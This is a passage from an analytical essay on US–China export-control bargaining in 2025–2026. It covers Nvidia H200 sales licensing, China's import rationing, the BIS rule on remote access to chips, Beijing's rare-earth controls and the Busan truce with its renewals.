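On 8 December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in Busan that autumn, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Caixin's *U.S. to Allow Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China With 25% Cut* (2025) reports Trump's statement that Xi had "responded positively". Caixin describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20 and about 18 months behind Nvidia's latest technology. The chip is essentially the banned H100 with more and faster memory. AMD and Intel would get similar terms, but Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained barred from sale to China.

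BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse a licence for chips of this class, as explained in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Under the new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they would consider each application on its merits. The text in the Federal Register sets several conditions:

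- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, with enough supply for American customers.
- Production for China must not divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Sales to China cannot exceed half the volume sold to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have adequate security procedures and screen its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

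The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect its 25 per cent. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and a presidential proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on such chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the rule and the proclamation together carried out Trump's December announcement. If the customs value equals the sale price, the government collects $250 million on $1 billion of chips.

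This arrangement is easier to defend in court than the August deal because the government is charging a duty on imports, not a tax on exports or a fee for a licence. A court might still treat the duty as an export tax or licence fee, since the chips enter the United States only because the licence requires it.

### China's import limits

The US issued its first licence for the H200 in February 2026, covering small amounts for named customers. Nvidia told investors that month that it did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July more Chinese companies had US approval, but deliveries were still negligible.

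China then began to admit some chips under case-by-case import licences, starting with ByteDance and Tencent. US licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The first shipments made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, as reported in The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

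Sales grew in the following quarter. On 17 November, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the three months to 25 October. She also said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales made up about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

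Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. That omission alone means little, because Nvidia had also left them out in August, just before its best quarter of licensed sales. The most likely cause of the halt is a lack of import approvals. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Most of the chips in Hong Kong cannot have been part of the $2.4 billion, because that would work out to $4,000 per chip, about a third of what Chinese companies were paying for the much weaker H20 in early 2025.

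Beijing's handling of the H200 supports the industrial-policy explanation. Washington had offered China a far better chip, but Beijing let in only a fraction of the number approved. The ration of about 10,000 chips per company was more likely a way to meet urgent needs while leaving most of the market to Chinese suppliers. If Beijing had been holding out for Blackwell, it is less clear why it would have admitted any H200s. Admitting some also suggests that it did not consider the security risk prohibitive. Bargaining may still have played some part, and Beijing had little reason to discourage the idea that a better offer might change its mind.

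### How far Chinese chips have weakened the lever

In August 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips lagged behind Nvidia's best but compared well with the models Nvidia could sell in China, according to Gordon. A year later, James described Chinese-made chips as dominating the domestic market. That limits what Washington can gain by offering or withholding an older Nvidia chip. But Chinese companies took the H200s they were allowed to import, and AsiaOne reported that their demand for computing power was growing. Import limits also inflate the market share of domestic chips, which makes it a poor guide to their performance.

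China can also reduce its dependence on American chips by using less computing power for the same work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that use less computing power after the 2022 controls. It also tracked how often developers copied code repositories for language models to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The study shows an association and cannot rule out other causes, such as the growing quality of Chinese models. Still, the pattern is consistent with Chinese developers seeing American supplies as unreliable, a view that repeated reversals over the H20 can only have strengthened.

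### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. Quartz (2026) reported that they have needed a US licence since 2023 to buy advanced chips, even for subsidiaries abroad, and that BIS restated this in May 2026. But they could rent computing power from another company's data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict this in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on 16 November and which took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is a combined processing-performance score of 12 million, equal to about 5,000 H20s or 800 H200s,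 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The rule makes three other main changes. It requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling, but exempts shipments to American companies there if the exporter reports them. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a company from a restricted country falls outside the controls. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced. BIS's summary of the rule lists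 no change to the January policy on selling H200s directly to China.

The restriction on remote access could restore some of the leverage the United States lost when Beijing limited chip imports. As long as Chinese companies could use American chips abroad, Beijing could block imports with little harm to China. Blocking them will do more harm if the overseas supply also shrinks. BIS will judge these applications case by case, so officials could offer approvals as a concession in later talks. The Treasury, whose secretary had negotiated with China in 2025, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). On 17 November, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China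 Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

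## China's October 2025 rare-earth controls and the Busan truce

The summer's calm ended on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies owned by organisations on the list. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations it names, and BIS usually refuses one. Previously, the restrictions covered a subsidiary only if BIS had listed it by name. The new Affiliates Rule applied them automatically to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations (BIS, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025). BIS added the stakes together, so the rule would cover a firm if two listed companies held 30 and 25 per cent of it. The rule took effect almost at once, with some exceptions lasting up to 60 days. It affected about 20,000 Chinese companies, according to Caixin (2025).

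China responded on 9 October with six announcements, which the law firm Pillsbury lists as Nos. 55 to 58, 61 and 62. They added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the seven that MOFCOM had controlled since April. They also restricted processing equipment and technology, some battery and graphite materials, and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a MOFCOM spokesman presented the measures as a response to both the Affiliates Rule and the risk of buyers diverting Chinese materials. Officials had probably prepared at least some of the controls before the Affiliates Rule came out, since ten days is little time to draft six technical announcements.

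### How a Chinese licence could apply abroad

The most ambitious of the six was No. 61. As CSET translated it, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for certain shipments between two places outside mainland China. A company would have had to work through four questions:

1. Is the product on the list? The list covers samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, and any parts or modules with such magnets inside. It also covers sputtering targets, the pieces of material from which chip factories deposit thin films.
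2. Do rare earths from China make up at least 0.1 per cent of its value? If so, it needs a licence.
3. If not, did the manufacturer use controlled Chinese technology, for example to refine the metals or make the magnets? As Mayer Brown reads the rules, that also brings a product under Chinese jurisdiction.
4. Who will use it, and for what? MOFCOM would in principle refuse military users, companies on its own control lists and subsidiaries in which those companies hold at least 50 per cent.

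MOFCOM would decide case by case when the product was for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include all the leading AI chips, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. It would do the same when the product was for the equipment and materials used to make either kind of chip, or for AI research with potential military uses.

An example with invented prices shows how far the rule could reach. A Japanese company buys Chinese dysprosium, which already needs a licence to leave China, and uses $3 worth of it in a $60 magnet. Dysprosium makes up 5 per cent of the magnet's value, so the company needs a second Chinese licence to sell it to a motor maker in Germany. The German company builds the magnet into a $600 motor. The share falls to 0.5 per cent, which is still above the 0.1 per cent threshold, so the company needs a third licence to ship the motor to the United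 States. An American manufacturer then puts four of these motors into a $10,000 robot arm that moves silicon wafers. The arm contains $12 of dysprosium, or 0.12 per cent of its value, so the manufacturer would need a fourth licence from Beijing to sell it to a chip factory in Taiwan. If the arm cost $15,000, the share would be 0.08 per cent, which is below the threshold.

Each seller in the chain also had to give the next buyer a declaration of the Chinese share. The rules for foreign-made goods were to start on 1 December, but those for Chinese-made goods re-exported by foreign companies applied immediately.

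Jones Day (2025) compares the Chinese rule to two long-standing US rules, the de minimis rule for foreign goods with a certain share of controlled American content and the foreign direct product rule for foreign goods made with American technology. China's treatment of subsidiaries resembled the US Affiliates Rule. In a statement carried by the Gansu government as *China defends rare earth export controls, urges U.S. to manage differences*, MOFCOM pointed out that the lowest American content threshold is 0 per cent. MOFCOM had no inspectors in German or American ports, so its main way to enforce the rule against foreign companies would have been to cut off future supplies to any that ignored it.

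### From the tariff threat to Busan

On 10 October, Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both from 1 November or sooner. The tariff would have risen to 130 per cent, according to *Trump to hike China tariffs to 130% and impose software export controls* (Ma, 2025). The S&P 500 share index fell 2.7 per cent, its biggest daily fall since April. Trump also suggested that he would not hold his planned meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea later that month. In his post, he complained about China's controls but did not say what would stop the tariff.

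On 15 October, US officials made it clearer that they wanted China to halt the controls. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called them a "global supply-chain power grab" but added that China had not yet put the new system into practice and could still change course, according to Reuters' *US officials blast China's actions on rare earths* (2025). Bessent said the two governments could extend their tariff truce by more than the usual 90 days if China halted its plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025).

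MOFCOM had already said its controls were "not export bans", CGTN reported. On 16 October it said it would keep them but approve most applications, according to Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025).

Bessent and Greer then met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October. Afterwards Bessent said that the 100 per cent tariff was "effectively off the table" and that he expected China to postpone its controls for a year. He also said that the United States would not change its own export controls (Flatley and Xiao, 2025, *U.S., China tee up sweeping trade deal for Trump, Xi to finalize*). Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. That day, MOFCOM announced that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule.

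The main terms appear in MOFCOM's remarks on the talks and in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (1 November 2025).

| | Suspended or cut | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Affiliates Rule, for one year; measures against Chinese shipping, for one year; 24 points of the reciprocal tariff, for another year; 10 points of the fentanyl tariff | The other 10 points of the reciprocal tariff; the Entity List; controls on advanced chips |
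| China | The 9 October controls, for one year; a ban on selling certain minerals to the United States, until 27 November 2026; retaliatory tariffs and shipping measures | Licensing of the seven rare earths controlled since April; a ban on dual-use exports to US military users |

China imposed the minerals ban in December 2024 in retaliation for new American chip controls. The ban covered gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and came with stricter checks on graphite.

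The two governments described one part of the deal differently. According to the White House, China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which meant "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". In its remarks, MOFCOM mentioned neither general licences nor the April controls. A general licence makes a control easier to comply with, but the issuing government can still withdraw it. The April system also remained in force after the deal. Exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven elements more than a year later, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

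According to the White House, China also promised to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years, to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl, and to end its investigations of American chip companies.

### Who gave way?

Asia Times (2025) reported that Bessent credited Trump's tariff threat, which he said had given him "a great deal of negotiating leverage". The timing gives him some support, since China refused to dismantle its controls on 16 October and agreed to suspend them two weeks later. But by then the United States had offered much more than the withdrawal of its threat, including a tariff cut and the suspension of a rule that Bessent had apparently just ruled out changing. Washington would not have needed to add these if the threat had been enough by itself.

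Beijing also had reasons to retreat that had little to do with the tariff. As the talks began, Ma wrote that China's controls applied to buyers everywhere and that some on Wall Street thought Beijing had gone too far. Bessent later told the Financial Times that the "global backlash" had slightly alarmed Chinese officials, according to a summary titled *Bessent: China "Made A Real Mistake"*.

The opposite view is that China got what it wanted. The political economist Alvin Camba, who is otherwise sceptical of China's lever, writes in *The Burn and the Choke* (2026) that the threat to American industry secured the pause in the Affiliates Rule. MOFCOM had named the rule among its grievances on 12 October, and its account of the deal lists the suspensions of the rule and of China's October controls in a single point. Beijing suspended controls that had not existed on 8 October and kept its older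 ones. In George's terms, China persuaded an opponent to undo a completed action, which is harder than persuading it to stop partway. The success was limited, however, because Washington suspended the rule without repealing it, and China also had to buy soybeans and drop its retaliation.

Bessent told the Financial Times that the two countries had reached an "equilibrium", in which China could no longer use rare earths as leverage because the United States had "offsetting measures". This is close to a claim of mutual deterrence. Deterrence could explain why the 100 per cent tariff, the software controls and the 0.1 per cent rule were not carried out. It fits the Affiliates Rule less well, because that rule had been in force for six weeks when the suspension began. It would also not explain why Washington cut a tariff it was already charging.

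A trade of the US Affiliates Rule for China's October controls explains more of the deal than any one of these verdicts. Beijing did slightly better from the trade because it mostly gave up rules that had not yet taken effect. The tariff threat probably made it more eager to settle, but there is no way to tell how much it would have conceded without it.

### Deadlines and renewals

Both governments delayed the start of their measures, which gave the other side time to negotiate. China's rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December, 53 days after they were announced. Trump's tariff was due to start a month earlier, 22 days after he announced it. The last exceptions to the Affiliates Rule were due to expire on 29 November, two days before the Chinese start date, although this may be a coincidence.

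The dates worked as deadlines to some extent. Greer used the delay to argue that China could still change course, and the leaders settled two days before the tariff was to begin. But before the dispute broke out, they had already planned to meet during a regional summit in South Korea. A meeting that both leaders want to present as a success also creates a deadline, so the tariff's effect is hard to separate from the meeting's.

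The suspensions gave each side a reason to expect restraint, since Beijing could revive the October controls if Washington revived the Affiliates Rule, and vice versa. That provides some of the assurance that Pauly considers necessary, because each government's own behaviour affects whether it is punished. But the suspensions expire by default, so a government that had kept every promise could still face the old restrictions unless the other agreed to renew them. Pillsbury noted that China's legal framework remained intact and advised companies to keep tracking Chinese materials in their supply chains.

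When the one-year suspensions ended, both governments renewed them for only two months. BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On 9 November 2026, China likewise extended its suspension of the October controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also continued to suspend its export ban on 16 American organisations, although exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

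The minerals ban has a slightly later timetable. On 24 November, MOFCOM extended the ban's suspension to 27 January 2027 (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*, 2026). The separate ban on sales to American military users is still in place (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

A week before that extension, MOFCOM had threatened countermeasures over the new US rule on remote access to chips. It could have let the minerals ban return on 28 November but chose not to. This suggests that Beijing wanted to keep the dispute over chips from ending the truce, although it may have been saving its response for January.

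Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Their earlier meetings had created a joint Board of Trade and a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits. Ng reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. After that meeting, their officials would have only a few weeks before the first suspensions expire.

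### How long the rare-earth lever will last

Camba argues that American chip controls will outlast China's rare-earth leverage. In his view, a rare-earth cut-off does most of its damage at the start. Shortages push up prices, and mines and refineries outside China that were too expensive to build start to look profitable. After China's dispute with Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan diversified its suppliers. A cut-off also hurts Chinese magnet and motor manufacturers, because hoarding and speculation raise prices in China.

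By contrast, he thinks officials can aim chip controls at particular levels of performance, and that each new generation of chips gives Washington something better to withhold. The United States and its allies also control roughly 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, so China cannot easily replace the withheld chips with its own.

Camba expected the lack of good substitutes to limit Beijing's efforts to keep out the H200, but Beijing went on to block most imports of the chip. The block affects his point about chipmaking equipment less, because refusing finished chips does not give China the machines to make its own.

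Camba also asks what would happen if both governments pushed their controls to the limit, but in 2025 they reached a deal three weeks after the October announcements. In that kind of bargaining, China's leverage only has to outlast the next round of talks, and many of the projects he lists would not reach planned capacity until the early 2030s. He accepts that supplies of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will grow more slowly than those of light ones, because they are harder to separate and buyers depend almost entirely on Chinese processing. China has required licences for dysprosium and terbium since April 2025.

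By contrast, Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees Beijing's retaliation as bold but calibrated in *China's Long Economic War* (2025). In Liu's account, Beijing accepted some economic pain, left itself room to negotiate and kept other measures in reserve. This calibration could help China keep its leverage for longer. Camba himself blames the slow growth of alternatives on cheap and reliable Chinese supplies, so Beijing could keep its rivals' refineries unprofitable by threatening to stop exports but approving most of them.

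Western governments are trying to prevent that by paying for capacity the market would not build. The US government has funded processing projects in California, Texas and Utah and bought stakes in critical-mineral companies. Canada has conditionally approved facilities to refine samarium and gadolinium in Ontario. Stockpiles also provide some short-term protection. Camba reports that the American defence stockpile could sustain some military production for several months, and that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars.

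Other countries still depend on China for refined rare earths. The Bank of Finland estimates that China refined about five times as much as all other countries combined in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's estimate for 2024 is higher. China's leverage will probably be weaker by the early 2030s, at least for light rare earths, but it remains strong enough to matter when the suspensions expire in January.

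### The autumn dispute and George's four weightiest conditions

Each side's main demand was fairly easy for the other to grant. American officials cared a great deal about stopping a system that would have given Beijing a say over sales between third countries, and Greer called this one of the main aims of the Kuala Lumpur talks. China had done without that system until October. Beijing wanted relief for thousands of companies from the Affiliates Rule, which Washington had also only just introduced. The United States therefore cared more about the October controls and China cared more about the Affiliates Rule, which helps explain why they settled so quickly. By contrast, Japan's leaders faced a far larger demand during the oil embargo of 1941.

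Both sides were under moderate time pressure. Trump's tariff deadline came first, but China's controls threatened factories that had already run short of magnets that spring. The Affiliates Rule was the only main measure doing much immediate harm, so Beijing had a reason to settle even without the tariff.

The spring tariff increases had given both governments good reason to fear escalation. The fall in share prices on 10 October showed that carrying out Trump's threat would also hurt the United States. Bessent and Greer then said publicly that they did not want to escalate, which may have reassured Beijing but also weakened the threat. China similarly softened its own threat by promising to approve most applications.

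The Busan terms were much clearer than Geneva's. Both governments published what they would suspend and for how long. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year, and China did the same with its October controls. But the terms were vague about the April licensing system, the part of China's leverage that still operates every day. If Beijing slows license approvals again, Washington can call it a breach of the deal, and Beijing can reply that it never publicly agreed to give the system up.
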